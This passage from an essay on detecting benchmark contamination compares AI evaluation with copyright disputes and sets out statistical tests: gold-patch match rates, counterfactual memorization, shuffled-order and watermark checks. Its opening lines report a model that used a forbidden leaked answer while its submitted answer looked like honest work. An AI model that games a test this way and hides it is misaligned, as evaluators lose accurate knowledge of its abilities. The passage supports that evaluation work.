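The submitted answer alone would have looked like honest work, but the written reasoning and the internal activity both showed that the model had used the leaked answer. Recall from training may be harder to detect. The instructions had marked the leaked answer as forbidden, but memorized answers carry no such label, so the same features might stay inactive. Outsiders also can't check the internal activity of most leading models, because the developers don't share access to it.

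### Copying without knowing it

Courts have had to decide whether someone copied a work when even that person didn't know. In the best-known case, *Bright Tunes Music Corp. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1976), Judge Richard Owen of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York found that George Harrison's song "My Sweet Lord" unintentionally copied "He's So Fine," a 1963 hit by the Chiffons.

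Harrison could describe how he wrote much of the song. After leaving a press conference in Copenhagen, he alternated between two chords on his guitar and fitted the words "Hallelujah" and "Hare Krishna" to them. Other musicians joined in, and the group finished the song in a London studio about a week later. This was real creative work, and Owen accepted that neither Harrison nor Billy Preston, who made the first recording, knew they were using the other tune.

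The evidence of copying came from the music. "He's So Fine" repeats one short phrase four times, then a second phrase four times. "My Sweet Lord" repeats the same first phrase four times and the same second phrase three times. Both songs add the same extra note in the second repetition of the second phrase. Neither phrase was new, but Harrison's own expert had never come across that sequence elsewhere. Harrison also knew the Chiffons' song. Owen concluded that Harrison's subconscious knew the combination would work, and that copying is still infringement when it is "subconsciously accomplished."

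The federal appeals court upheld the finding in *ABKCO Music Inc. v. Harrisongs Music, Ltd* (1983). Harrison's side argued that six years had passed between hearing one song and writing the other, but the judges thought the similarity was too striking for the delay to matter. They distinguished the case from a 1940 ruling about two nearly identical songs, whose shared themes were so simple that they were "likely to recur spontaneously." They also worried that copyright would be hard to enforce if forgetting the source were a defense.

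Buccafusco (2023), in *There's No Such Thing as Independent Creation*, argues that courts can't reliably answer the question that Owen answered. Owen's account resembles Freud's theory that the mind stores experiences permanently, even if people can't consciously recall them. Modern psychologists have found that people never store much of what they experience and forget or alter much of the rest. People also mistake others' ideas for their own, and vice versa. Yet creative work depends on memory. People with damage to the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory, do worse on tests of creativity.

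Buccafusco illustrates the problem with four imaginary works, each made up of five elements:

| Work | Elements |
|---|---|
| Earlier work 1 | A, B, C, D, E |
| Earlier work 2 | A, B, D, F, G |
| Earlier work 3 | A, C, D, E, F |
| New work | A, B, D, E, F |

The new work shares four elements with each of the three earlier works, and each of its elements appears in at least two of them. Even if its author has seen all three, nobody can tell from the elements which works the author remembered, if any, or whether the author found the combination independently. The same problem is larger for a model that has read thousands of similar programs.

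Buccafusco's example is persuasive because the works are so short and their elements so common. He also quotes a thought experiment by the law professor Jessica Litman, in which two schoolboys hear Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn" and both later write the same poem. One has completely forgotten hearing it, while the other is drawing on an unconscious memory. Buccafusco is right that no observer could tell the two cases apart. But the first boy would have to produce 50 lines of verse by coincidence, which is so improbable that a court could safely ignore it. Owen's inference needed only a pattern that people who hadn't heard the earlier song would be very unlikely to write, so it didn't depend on Freud.

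Buccafusco argues that copyright law should consider only how similar two works are, not whether one was copied from the other. This may suit a law meant to encourage new works, since society gains little from a second identical one. It would not work for a benchmark, because the correct answers may all be identical and the evaluator wants to know what else the solver can do.

### Measuring a matter of degree

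A scale without sharp boundaries can still be measured. Day turns gradually into night, but a light meter gives a useful reading at any hour. For memory, the corresponding measurement is how far an evaluator can change a problem before the model starts to fail. Here is how three of the students would do on changed versions of the round-table question:

| What the student remembers | Eight people | Nine people | Eight people, two of whom refuse to sit together |
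|---|---|---|---|
| The number 5,040 | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| Only the formula (*n* − 1)! | Correct | Correct (40,320) | Wrong |
| How to allow for rotations | Correct | Correct (40,320) | Correct (3,600), if the student also subtracts the 1,440 seatings in which the two are neighbors |

The results show how widely each student's knowledge applies, which is what someone choosing a student to solve other problems needs to know. The evaluator doesn't have to decide which of these students was really reasoning. The method has the same limits as other tests based on changed problems.

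The purpose of the test determines which kinds of memory should count. An employer who wants a Django programmer benefits if the model remembers where Django keeps its validators, because that helps with later bugs. Remembering the exact fix for an old bug has almost no value, since the project already contains that fix. A test of whether a model can help someone make a weapon should count recalled instructions in full, because they are just as dangerous as derived ones.

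BrowseComp is meant to test how well a model searches the web. A model can avoid searching by recalling a leaked answer or by deducing the answer from facts it already knows, and Anthropic didn't need to separate the two for this use. Mythos Preview answered 24.0 percent of the questions without the web, and those answers are weak evidence of its ability to search.

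## How often independent solvers produce the same answer

When a model's patch matches the gold patch, one evaluator may call it proof of memorization while another says any competent programmer would have written the same thing. They disagree about how often solvers who have never seen the patch would produce it anyway. People seldom measure that rate, but a 1980s lawsuit over computer chips led to an early attempt.

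### The clean-room microcode

Intel's 8086 and 8088 processors depend on microcode, a small program inside the chip that breaks each software instruction into steps for the hardware. In March 1984, the Japanese company NEC launched two faster chips, the V20 and V30, that could replace Intel's and run the same software. Intel accused NEC of copying its microcode.

Intel had good evidence that NEC had access to its microcode. *Intel vs NEC* (Babbage, 2023) recounts that Hiroaki Kaneko, an engineer who worked on NEC's microcode, had earlier extracted and studied Intel's. Intel's microcode used 21-bit instructions and NEC's used 29-bit ones, but both handled one hardware bug in the same way. The Los Angeles Times' *Intel vs. NEC* (1988) reports that Intel also pointed to similar errors and to the speed of NEC's work. NEC replied that the hardware had required the similarities.

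In 1986, NEC's lawyers set up a clean room to produce replacement microcode in case they lost. Digital Law Online's *New Software from Old* explains that in a clean room, one team studies the original program and describes what it does, and a second team, which has never seen the original, writes a new program from the description. Altai later used a limited version for its rewrite.

NEC's second team was one man, Gary Davidian, who had written microcode for minicomputers but had never worked with Intel's designs. He received specifications for NEC's chips, a program that simulated them, and a set of tests that his code had to pass. He had six months to write the microcode and finished in 15 days. According to Babbage, Davidian's code also had striking similarities to Intel's.

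Judge William Gray ruled in February 1989 that NEC had not infringed. He called Davidian's microcode "compelling evidence" and reasoned that the hardware might explain the similarities. NEC would have won even without that evidence, because Gray also found that Intel had forfeited its copyright by letting licensees sell chips without a copyright notice.

A control solver like Davidian can explain only the similarities that his own work repeats. If he wrote a routine the same way Intel and NEC did, the hardware is a likely reason. If he wrote it differently, the similarity between Intel's and NEC's versions still needs an explanation, even if the programs are alike elsewhere. When the hearings ended, Tech Monitor reported that NEC considered the clean-room code very similar to Intel's, while Intel saw significant differences.

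One programmer is also a very small sample. Suppose a judge began with no opinion about how often independent programmers would write a certain routine the way Intel did, then learned that Davidian had done so. The judge could conclude only that the true rate is probably between 16 and 99 percent. A match on that routine would then have a likelihood ratio between 1 and 6.

Davidian may not have been completely isolated from Intel's code either. He sent regular questions to NEC's headquarters in Tokyo, and an answer from someone who knew the code could have steered him toward it. A few years later, the chipmaker AMD revealed that the designers of its supposedly clean-room microcode had had access to Intel's. NEC would also have had less reason to show Davidian's work to the court if it had turned out differently.

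In the copyrightability section of *NEC Corp. v. Intel Corp*, Gray (1989) requires the accused copier to show that constraints limited the choices. The same rule would suit AI evaluation, because a developer who says that any good solver would have written the matching patch is also best able to test this by training a model that hasn't seen the patch.

### How often submissions match the gold patch

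In November 2025, the SWE-bench team counted how often the patches on its leaderboards match the gold patch. Its script removes comments and ignores files the gold patch doesn't change. It then checks whether every changed block of the gold patch, including the unchanged lines around it, appears word for word in the submission. A different variable name or one extra line inside a block prevents a match.

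These are the results, with one outlier left out of the average for Verified. Lite is a subset of 300 tasks.

| Benchmark | Average match rate | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|
| Verified | 6.7% (about 34 of 500 tasks) | 0 and 13% |
| Lite | 4% (12 of 300) | 0 and 11.2% |
| Full SWE-bench | 2.45% (about 56 of 2,294) | 0 and 4.05% |

The systems on these leaderboards may have trained on the fixes, so some of their matches may be recalled rather than reached independently. Recall can make a patch match the fix when it otherwise would not have, but it will rarely do the opposite. The figures are therefore an upper limit on the independent rate. If the same systems had never seen the fixes, they would have matched on at most about 6.7 percent of the tasks in Verified.

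Even an upper limit on the independent match rate is useful, because it sets a lower limit on the likelihood ratio. The match rate is *a* × *d* in the earlier formula, the chance that a solver without access gets the task right and also writes the reference version. If a model working from memory always reproduced the patch exactly, a match on an average task would have a likelihood ratio of at least 1/0.067, or about 15. If the model changed a detail such as a variable name half the time, the ratio would be at least 7.5.

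Few matches come from average tasks, however. Suppose that 50 of the 500 tasks are short fixes that half of all independent solvers would write identically, and that only 2 percent would match on each of the rest:

| Tasks | Independent match rate | Expected matches | Likelihood ratio of a match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 short fixes | 50% | 25 | 2 |
| 450 others | 2% | 9 | 50 |
| All 500 | 6.8% | 34 | 15 on average |

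Even with no memorization, this invented benchmark has almost exactly the match rate that the SWE-bench team found. About three-quarters of its matches are on short fixes, where a match is hardly any evidence of recall. Applying the average ratio of 15 to every match would greatly overstate the evidence for recall on those fixes and understate it for the other nine matches. Evaluators need a rate for each task, or at least for each kind of task.

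The upper limit also applies only to the systems the team counted. The averages include weak systems, which can't match many gold patches because they fail most tasks. A model that solves nearly everything could match more often through convergence alone. Weak systems may also partly explain why the rate is lower on the full benchmark than on Verified, though Verified's clearer and often easier tasks would produce the same gap.

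The SWE-bench team plans to ask for an explanation whenever a submission matches on more than 20 percent of tasks. This would catch someone who submitted all the gold patches, but it is a poor test for memorization. A model that would match on 34 tasks anyway and recalled another 50 would reach only 16.8 percent. A strong model that had seen none of the answers could get closer to the threshold. Quick fixes make up 39 percent of Verified, so writing the obvious patch for half of them would bring it to 19.5 percent.

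The script has flagged one submission, a 2024 system called Honeycomb, which appeared to match the gold patch on 78.7 percent of Verified tasks and 87.2 percent of Lite tasks. The system had solved a far smaller share of the tasks, which made no sense because a copy of the gold patch should pass the tests.

The file for Verified contained 2,236 patches instead of 500. Of the 500 that belonged there, only 16 (3.2 percent) matched the gold patch. The other 1,736 matched at an extremely high rate, and the team thinks the most plausible explanation is that someone included gold patches by accident. The grading software ignored the extra patches, so they didn't affect the score. The team had earlier asked for a technical report and received no reply.

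### Counting matches beyond the expected number

Testing specialists who look for copying between exam candidates don't use a fixed alarm level. They estimate how many answers two candidates would share if neither had copied, and then ask whether the actual number is surprisingly high. One widely used measure is ω (omega), which the psychometrician James Wollack introduced in 1997:

ω = (observed matches − expected matches) / standard deviation of the number of matches

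The expected number of matching answers depends on the ability of the suspected copier. For each question, the examiner estimates the probability *p* that a candidate of that ability would independently choose the other candidate's answer, whether right or wrong. The sum of these probabilities is the expected number of matches, and the standard deviation is the square root of the sum of *p*(1 − *p*).

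Suppose an exam has 100 questions and *p* is 0.6 for each. The expected number of matches is 60, and the standard deviation is √(100 × 0.6 × 0.4), or 4.9. If the two candidates match on 75 questions, ω is (75 − 60)/4.9, or about 3.1. Chance would produce a result at least that high about once in 900 comparisons. Fifty candidates make 1,225 pairs, so an examiner who checked every pair should expect one or two false alarms at this level.

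The result depends heavily on *p*. If the candidates had the same teacher and would independently agree on 70 percent of the questions, the expected number of matches would be 70 and ω would fall to 1.1, so the 75 matches would be unremarkable.

An evaluator could use the same calculation for gold patches, with *p* as the chance that an independent solver would write the gold patch for each task. Adjusting for ability would matter a great deal. Suppose control models solve 40 percent of 500 tasks, or 200, and match the gold patch on 20 of them, while a newer model matches on 45. If the expected number of matches is 20 and all tasks are treated alike, the newer model's ω is 5.7, which looks like strong evidence of memorization. But if the newer model solves 80 percent of the tasks, and one in ten of its correct patches would match by convergence, as with the control models, the expected number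 is 40 and ω is only 0.8.

The method works only when correct answers can differ, or when the evaluator compares two solvers' wrong answers. On a test like AIME, where each problem has one correct answer, the number of matches with the answer key is the model's score, so using it to tell memorization from reasoning is again circular.

### Training with and without the answer

The most direct way to find out how a model would do without having seen a problem is to train it without that problem. *Counterfactual memorization* is the name for the difference this makes. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) adapts the definition from earlier work on image and text classifiers' labels:

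mem(*x*) = average performance on *x* of models trained with *x* − average performance on *x* of models trained without *x*

Performance can mean whatever the evaluator wants to measure, such as whether a model solves the problem or whether it writes the gold patch word for word. Here are two imaginary problems, each tested on 200 models that trained with it and 200 that trained without it:

| Problem | Correct when trained with it | Correct when trained without it | Counterfactual memorization |
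|---|---|---|---|
| Routine | 95% | 90% | 5 points |
| Unusual | 95% | 10% | 85 points |

Models that have seen both problems do equally well on them, but only the unusual problem shows much memorization. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) restates the definition to require a large difference, so the routine problem wouldn't count. The third column gives a direct measurement of *a*, which removes the circularity.

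Researchers train each model on a random part of the data, so each one has seen some of the problems and serves as a control for the rest. They can use the same set of models for every problem, but training the set still takes a lot of compute. The survey *Undesirable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) describes an experiment that used 400 models. The texts with high counterfactual memorization were generally unconventional, such as passages in capitals, tables and multilingual pages. This is expected of a measure that allows for convergence, since models can predict conventional text without having seen it.

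*TRAP* (2026) points out that training one model on a random half of the data and another on the rest gives an unbiased but noisy estimate of the effect. With the routine problem above, a single pair would show no difference 86 percent of the time. With the unusual problem, the model that had seen it would succeed and the other would fail about 86 percent of the time. One pair can therefore often detect a large effect, though not reliably. Small effects are hard to detect even with 400 models, because the margin of error on the routine problem's 5-point difference would still be about 5 points.

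The comparison is even harder for a model that already exists. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) describes the problem in the terms economists use to study the effects of policies. A model either was or wasn't trained on an item, so researchers can observe only one of the two outcomes in the formula and have to estimate the other. This is difficult for a single item, so the average effect over many items is a more realistic target.

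Developers of a new benchmark could measure that average without training any models by publishing the answers to a random half of the problems and keeping the others private. If later models matched the published answers more often than the private ones, exposure would be the likely reason, because the two halves would otherwise be alike. This method won't work for SWE-bench because its fixes were public before the benchmark existed.

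Removing an item from the training data doesn't always prevent a model from learning its content, because near-copies may remain, as they did in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. If a control model has learned from these copies, independent agreement will look more common than it is, and memorization will look less common.

### Choosing control solvers

People are the obvious controls for a coding task because they don't have a language model's training data, but it takes many of them to show that a detail is rare. If ten programmers attempt a task and none of them writes a certain comment, the true rate could still be as high as 26 percent, so a match on the comment might have a likelihood ratio of only 4. To show that the rate is below 1 percent, and the ratio therefore at least 100, about 300 programmers would have to attempt the task without a match. At 15 minutes each, that would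 take 75 hours in total.

Programmers who know Django well enough to serve as controls may have already read the corrected code, and those who ask an AI assistant for help are no longer independent of the models. NEC avoided the first problem by choosing someone from another part of the industry, but such people can be expensive. According to a book about Intel, Davidian earned $250,000 from the project, though he disclaimed the figure when the book's author put it to him.

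Models trained before an answer existed are much cheaper and can attempt a task hundreds of times, but for older benchmarks they are too weak. Any model too old to have seen the SWE-bench fixes would produce very few correct patches, mostly for the easiest tasks, where solvers converge most often. Its failures on the other tasks would be no evidence of how often competent solvers agree.

Newer problems don't have this drawback. An evaluator could run today's best models on bugs that programmers fixed this month and save the models' patches. When later models attempt the same bugs, perhaps after training on the fixes, the evaluator could check the saved patches to see how often capable models wrote the gold patch without having seen it. The evaluator would still have to allow for the later models' greater ability, as in the calculation above.

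The best control would be a copy of the tested model trained on the same data without the answer, because it would have nearly the same ability and tendencies. Only the developer can make one, and they would have to remove paraphrases of the answer too. Training a large model twice to check a benchmark is hard to justify, and a smaller copy would cost less but be weaker.

### When the controls resemble each other

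Using many different models as controls may not solve the problem of small samples, because models are less independent than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. One of its datasets has 71 models and questions with three wrong options each, so models that chose among the wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. The models agreed substantially more often than that. Two related models from Meta, one of which can also process images, agreed on 97 percent of the questions that both got wrong.

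Models agreed more often when they shared a developer or an architecture. In a larger dataset of 349 models, sharing a developer was associated with 6.6 percentage points more agreement. More accurate models also made more similar errors, even when they had different developers. The strongest models an evaluator could use as controls are therefore the least independent of each other.

By a simple statistical formula, *n* solvers with a correlation of *ρ* between any two of them provide about as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent solvers. Twenty models with a correlation of 0.5 provide about as much as two independent ones. If all twenty write the same line of code, the evaluator learns much less about how programmers in general would write it than if twenty independent solvers had agreed.

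How an evaluator should treat agreement among the control models depends on why they agree. If they have all seen the gold patch, they are recalling the same answer, and an evaluator who treats this as convergence will mistake a memorized answer for an independent one. But if none of them has seen it and they agree because they learned the same coding habits, the tested model probably has those habits too, so the estimate should include their agreement. Suppose 5 percent of human programmers but 40 percent of clean models would write a certain helper function. When a model writes that function, the likelihood ratio in favor of memorization is 2.5, but an evaluator who used only human controls would put it at 20.

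Other models are a better basis than people for estimating how often a model would reach the same answer by independent reasoning, provided those models really haven't seen the answer in training. Human solvers are still a useful check, because comparing against them can reveal an answer that is common among models but rare among people. Models could share such an answer because they tend to approach the problem the same way or because they all saw it in training. To find out which, the evaluator would have to search the training data or test a newer problem.

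Agreement can also come from the problem itself, even when every answer is wrong according to the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines ten-option questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. If the models had chosen among the wrong options at random, about 23 percent of them would have picked the most popular one. The actual share ranged from about that level to 100 percent. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models gave the same supposedly wrong answer. On six of those, the answer key was mistaken or the question had more than one correct option.

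## Whether shared errors and arbitrary details prove recall

Two solvers often give the same correct answer because the problem determines it. But when the same misprint appears in two books, one author probably copied from the other, since nothing about the subject would lead both to it. Courts have reasoned this way since the nineteenth century, and some directory publishers have planted false entries to catch copiers.

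*List Pub. Co. v. Keller*, an 1887 ruling by a federal court in New York, compares two directories of the city's fashionable residents. The older one, *The List*, had about 6,000 names out of the 313,000 in the general city directory. Its rival, the *Social Register*, had about 3,500, of which more than 2,800 were also in *The List*. If both compilers had picked names at random, they would have shared only about 67. But both were looking for the same fashionable people, and anyone who listed a person had to give the same address. The judge called the overlap "quite inconclusive" on its own.

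The two books also shared 39 errors, including misprints, wrong addresses, and entries for dead people and people who had never existed. The judge thought these made a strong case for copying and granted a preliminary injunction. The defense said the *Social Register* came from private visiting lists. Such lists might have explained some of the errors, but the defense never produced them.

A shared error is stronger evidence of copying than a shared correct answer because it has a higher likelihood ratio. This ratio is the probability of a match if one compiler copied another, divided by its probability if they worked independently. If nearly every careful compiler would print a resident's correct address, a match on it has a ratio close to 1. If only one in 1,000 would print a particular wrong address, a match on that address has a ratio of about 1,000.

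A few shared errors can be coincidence. In *General Drafting Co. v. Andrews* (1930), a Second Circuit case about road maps, the judges accepted that one or two shared misspellings might have arisen by chance, or because the accused mapmaker had once worked for the plaintiff, but they did not accept this for sixteen. The maps also shared details that were arbitrary rather than wrong, such as roads that stopped short of their real ends and town symbols moved to make room for lettering. The judges thought the triviality of these details strengthened the case for copying, because a mapmaker who consulted a rival's map only to check his own work wouldn't bother to check them.

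The number of errors that the second work did not repeat also matters. If the original map had 1,600 misspellings and an independent mapmaker would repeat one in a hundred, we would expect sixteen matches. Real road maps have far fewer misspellings, but a large benchmark can contain hundreds of wrong answers.

### Agreeing with a wrong answer key

A benchmark's answer key is sometimes wrong, and a model that has memorized the key should repeat its mistakes. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for a test in which a model chooses the dictionary sense of a word in context. One question concerns a church that "stands amid the fields." The published key defined "fields" as open plains, but lexicographers decided that it meant enclosed farmland.

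Three lexicographers reviewed the suspicious labels and changed 211 of them, leaving a corrected test of 4,861 questions. Philippov and colleagues then graded the same responses against both keys. Since only the changed labels can alter a grade, their counts show how each system did on those 211 questions:

| System | Gave the old, wrong answer | Gave the corrected answer | Gave another answer |
|---|---|---|---|
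| GPT-5.5 | 5 (2%) | 190 (90%) | 16 (8%) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 (8%) | 177 (84%) | 17 (8%) |
| ConSeC | 79 (37%) | 113 (54%) | 19 (9%) |
| BEM | 79 (37%) | 95 (45%) | 37 (18%) |

The two large language models contradicted the published key on more than 90 percent of these questions, so they were evidently not reciting it. (Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18 of the 211 for Claude Fable 5, whose safety filter had refused them.)

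ConSeC and BEM, older programs built for this one task, matched the test key's errors far more often, but they could have done so without seeing the test. Both learned from SemCor, a separate collection of hand-labelled sentences that also contains errors. When Philippov and colleagues had a newer model relabel SemCor and retrained the programs on it, the programs scored several points higher on tests that had not been relabelled. The programs had probably learned mistakes that human labellers tend to make, including some that the people who wrote the test key also made.

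We therefore need a base rate for a natural error, just as we do for a correct answer. Suppose a model that had memorized the key would repeat a wrong label 95 percent of the time. If clean solvers would choose that label 37 percent of the time, as ConSeC did, a match favors memorization by a likelihood ratio of only about 2.5. If they would choose it 8 percent of the time, the ratio is about 12.

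The 2 percent figure for GPT-5.5 is too low to serve as a base rate. The lexicographers reviewed only labels that a panel built mainly around GPT-5.5 had disputed, so they rarely saw wrong labels that GPT-5.5 agreed with. Claude Fable 5 came out after the panel had finished, so its 8 percent is a better estimate, but it may also be too low because strong models tend to make similar errors. Using models to find mistakes in an answer key also tends to hide memorization, because a model that has memorized the key won't dispute it. To measure how often models repeat wrong answers, people would have to review a random sample of the questions.

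### The old answer to a changed question

Changing a question turns its published answer into an error that a model may repeat. Zhao and colleagues counted how often models gave the original answer to their reversed mathematics problems, which they call answer anchoring. These are the rates across all the models they tested:

| Source of the problems | Year | Gave the original answer |
|---|---|---|
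| GSM8K | 2021 | 1.4% |
| MATH-500 | 2021 | 2.9% |
| MGSM (GSM8K problems in several languages) | 2022 | 1.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 2024 | 1.1% |
| AIME 2025 | 2025 | 0.4% |
| AgentCoMa (arithmetic and common sense) | 2026 | 0.2% |

The older benchmarks have higher rates, as expected if models have memorized some of the answers. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and in the size of their answers, and a wrong answer is more likely to match a small whole number by accident than a large one. The two AIME exams are the fairest comparison because they have the same format. Anchoring was almost three times as common on the 2024 exam as on the 2025 exam. However, each exam has only about 30 problems, and some of the models came out after the 2025 exam.

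A more serious difficulty is that a reversed question states the original answer. In the earlier baker example, a model that gives $36 as the price of a loaf may have copied the number from the question or misread what it had to find. Zhao and colleagues also tried a cruder version that kept the original GSM8K question in the text and added a second one. Models gave the original answer 5.7 percent of the time, four times as often as with the properly rewritten questions. In many of these cases, the model may have answered the original question instead of the added one.

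The best evidence of recall is a response whose arithmetic makes sense only as a way to reach the original answer. In one example, a model correctly calculated that a length was −1 feet. It then wrote that a length can't be negative and that 100 − |−1| = 20, when the correct result is 99, and gave the original answer, 20. The model could still have taken the 20 from the question rather than recalled it. Only about a tenth of the anchored responses on MATH-500 contained inconsistent arithmetic of this kind, and Zhao and colleagues call their evidence of memorization "suggestive rather than conclusive."

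A familiar answer can also come from habit. When O'Brien and colleagues changed the rules of arithmetic, models often went back to the ordinary ones. A model can still answer 133 to 123 + 10 under a new rule because it has learned ordinary addition, without remembering a test question.

A model may also be recalling an answer if it makes an error in its working, never corrects it, and still reaches the correct answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports finding these silent repairs only where contamination was likely. But every set of questions in that search included some old enough for the models to have seen, so the result is weak evidence of how often silent repairs occur on new problems. A model can also reach the correct answer by luck if a second error cancels the first.

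### Remembering the wrong options

The wrong options in a multiple-choice question are more arbitrary than the right one, because many other wrong answers would serve equally well. A solver doesn't need to remember which ones the author chose. Deng and colleagues use this in TS-Guessing, a test that hides one wrong option and asks the model to supply it.

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* describes running the test on six models with 513 questions from MMLU, a large set of exam questions. The model must guess a hidden answer option after seeing the question, the other options, and which option is correct. If at least half the words in its guess match the hidden option, the evaluators flag the question as contaminated. They also flag a question if the model can restore a single word removed from the question's text.

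The study puts the chance of exactly guessing a hidden option at about zero, and the chance of guessing a missing word at 0.002 percent, or one in 50,000. The second figure treats the word as a random draw from the whole vocabulary, but anyone can complete "At what ___ does water boil at sea level?" If half of all clean models would write "temperature," the likelihood ratio is 2 instead of 50,000. A hidden option can also be predictable. After "2 hours," "4 hours" and "6 hours," most people would guess "8 hours."

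*Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) adds the missing control by running TS-Guessing on newly written questions about finance and machine learning. Three models guessed the hidden options correctly much less often than on existing benchmarks, but they still got some right, probably because the options followed a pattern. The difference is evidence that the models had been exposed to the existing benchmarks, provided those benchmarks' options are no easier to predict than the new ones.

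*How Much Is Left Matters* (2026) makes the same point about completion tests. When shown 80 percent of each question, models exactly completed 8.6 percent of problems too new for them to have seen. The study recommends counting a match only if at least 15 words were missing, which would rule out most multiple-choice options. It also recommends checking whether models from other families supply the same text.

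*Data Contamination Can Cross Language Barriers* (2024) describes another test, *choice confusion*, which replaces a question's wrong options with the correct answers to other questions. A question about the capital of France might then offer Paris, photosynthesis, 1789 and the mitochondrion. This is much easier for a model that understands the question, but a model that has only learned which phrases are correct answers will recognize all four, so its score may barely rise or may even fall. The test reveals little about a model that already scores close to 100 percent, because its score has little room to rise.

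### Details that no reasoning could predict

All the tests so far need an estimate of how often a clean solver would match. When chance alone determines the detail, the evaluator can calculate that rate exactly.

The order of the questions in a benchmark file is often arbitrary, so knowledge of the subject matter doesn't help a model predict which question comes next. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) compares the probability that a model assigns to the file in its published order with the probabilities it assigns to shuffled versions. For a model that wasn't trained on the file, the published order is equivalent to another random shuffle, so it would have only a 1 in 100 chance of being assigned a higher probability than all of 99 shuffled copies.

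Oren and colleagues divide the file into about 50 blocks so that they can obtain smaller p-values without millions of shuffles. For each block, they take the log probability the model assigns to the published order and subtract the average log probability of the shuffled versions. If the model didn't train on the file, these differences should average zero, and they use a standard statistical test to check whether the average is significantly higher.

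They tried this on a small model trained on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted ten sets of test questions, each between 1 and 100 times. For each of the seven sets inserted at least 10 times, a result that strong would occur by chance less than once in 10 billion trials. The test missed all three sets inserted once, and further experiments put the detection threshold at around four copies. The test also requires the model's token probabilities.

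Oren and colleagues found little contamination in public models of the time. Their strongest evidence of it was for Mistral-7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, with a p-value of 0.001. But they report 38 p-values, and at least one of 38 would be that low by chance about 4 percent of the time.

The calculation fails if the order isn't arbitrary. Oren and colleagues left out 14 of MMLU's subject files because even models that couldn't have seen MMLU assigned a higher probability to the files' published order. *MEGAVERSE* (2023) reports contamination in nearly all the models it tested this way, on benchmarks that include XQuAD. XQuAD asks several questions about each passage, so a model that never saw it could still assign the published order a higher probability because that order keeps related questions together. Oren and colleagues advise benchmark creators to shuffle their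 questions before release and to announce that they did.

Creators can also write questions with several correct answers and choose one at random for the key, as Ishida and colleagues proposed in 2025. The round-table question could say, "Work out the number of seatings, then add either 0 or 1." Both 5,040 and 5,041 are correct, and a coin toss decides which one goes into the key. A perfect solver who hasn't seen the key will match it on about half the questions, even if it favors 0 or 1.

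A solver that hasn't seen the answer key can therefore expect to score at most 50 percent. On 100 such questions, a perfect solver without the key would match it on 65 or more only about once in 570 tests, so a score of 65 is good evidence that the key has leaked.

A weaker model can cheat and stay below the limit. Suppose a model has memorized 20 of the 100 keys and can solve 70 percent of the other 80 questions. It will match the key on the 20 it memorized and on half of the 56 it solves, for a score of 48. The evaluator can still catch it by looking only at valid answers. The model gave 76 valid answers and matched the key on 48, while an honest solver would match on 38 on average. An honest solver would have a match rate that high only 1 or 2 percent of the time, and almost never on a test of 1,000 questions with the same proportions.

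This avoids the circularity that affects ordinary benchmarks. If an answer is valid, a match has a likelihood ratio of 2 whether the question was easy or hard, so the evaluator doesn't need to know the model's ability. However, the score is noisier, and a perfect solver could easily score anywhere from 40 to 60 on 100 questions.

*DyePack* (2025) describes a version that leaves the real answers unchanged. The benchmark's creator adds items whose answers are chosen at random. If each item has *K* possible answers, a model that hasn't trained on the benchmark matches each chosen answer with probability 1/*K*. With eight added items and ten possible answers each, such a model would match four or more about once in 200 tests.

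### A statistical trace in the wording

The wording of a question can carry a hidden pattern, or watermark. In *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) had a language model reword each question before release. At every step, a secret key randomly divides the vocabulary into green and red halves, and the model favors green words. The division depends on the preceding words, so a reader won't notice the pattern. About 73 percent of the tokens are green in the question "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?"

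To test a model, the evaluator feeds it the reworded questions and records its top predicted token at each position. About half of these tokens will be green if the model hasn't trained on the questions, and a larger share will be green if it has.

Sander and colleagues trained small models from scratch and replaced a few of the 10,000 training batches with the benchmarks. The table gives the rise in accuracy and, in brackets, the probability that a clean model would show so strong a trace:

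| Contaminated batches | ARC-Easy | ARC-Challenge | MMLU (5,000 questions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.3 points (0.001) | +3.1 points (0.06) | +5.1 points (0.000002) |
| 8 | +9.5 points (0.000003) | +9.9 points (0.00003) | +10.2 points (below 10<sup>−12</sup>) |

The test works best on large benchmarks, which contain more tokens to count. After 16 contaminated batches, 53 percent of about 47,000 predictions on ARC-Easy were green. That is only slightly more than half, but chance would produce an excess this large less than once in 10<sup>38</sup> tests.

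Sander and colleagues describe this kind of probability as an upper limit on the chance that the model hasn't trained on the benchmark, which is the same confusion as in the doping example. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 models, only one of which has trained on the benchmark, and flags any result below 0.001. The evaluator will flag that model and about one that hasn't trained on the benchmark, so a flagged model has about an even chance of being one that hasn't.

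Watermarks have practical limits too. Rewording made some questions incoherent, and mathematics and code leave few words to vary. A developer who wants to cheat can reword the questions again or train only on the answers. *STAMP Your Content* (2025) reports that the watermark test found nothing when a weaker watermark appeared four times in the training data, but that STAMP's own method did detect the contamination. In that method, the benchmark's creator publishes one of several rewordings, keeps the rest secret, and checks whether the model assigns the published wording a higher probability than the secret ones.

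Creators have to add watermarks, planted items and random answers before they publish, so it is too late to protect SWE-bench in this way.

### From a seen benchmark to a recalled answer

Evidence can prove that someone copied from a book without proving that they copied all of it. In *RL Polk & Co. v. Musser* (1952), a federal court in Pennsylvania considered two directories of the city of Lebanon. Polk had planted fictitious people and streets in its directory, and 14 of them appeared in the rival one. The judge concluded that someone had copied them. But the rival had also paid 18 people to go from house to house, and they had collected 46,896 names. At most about 450 names came from anywhere else. The judge estimated that no more than 225 of the roughly 47,000 names were copied, and ruled against Polk.

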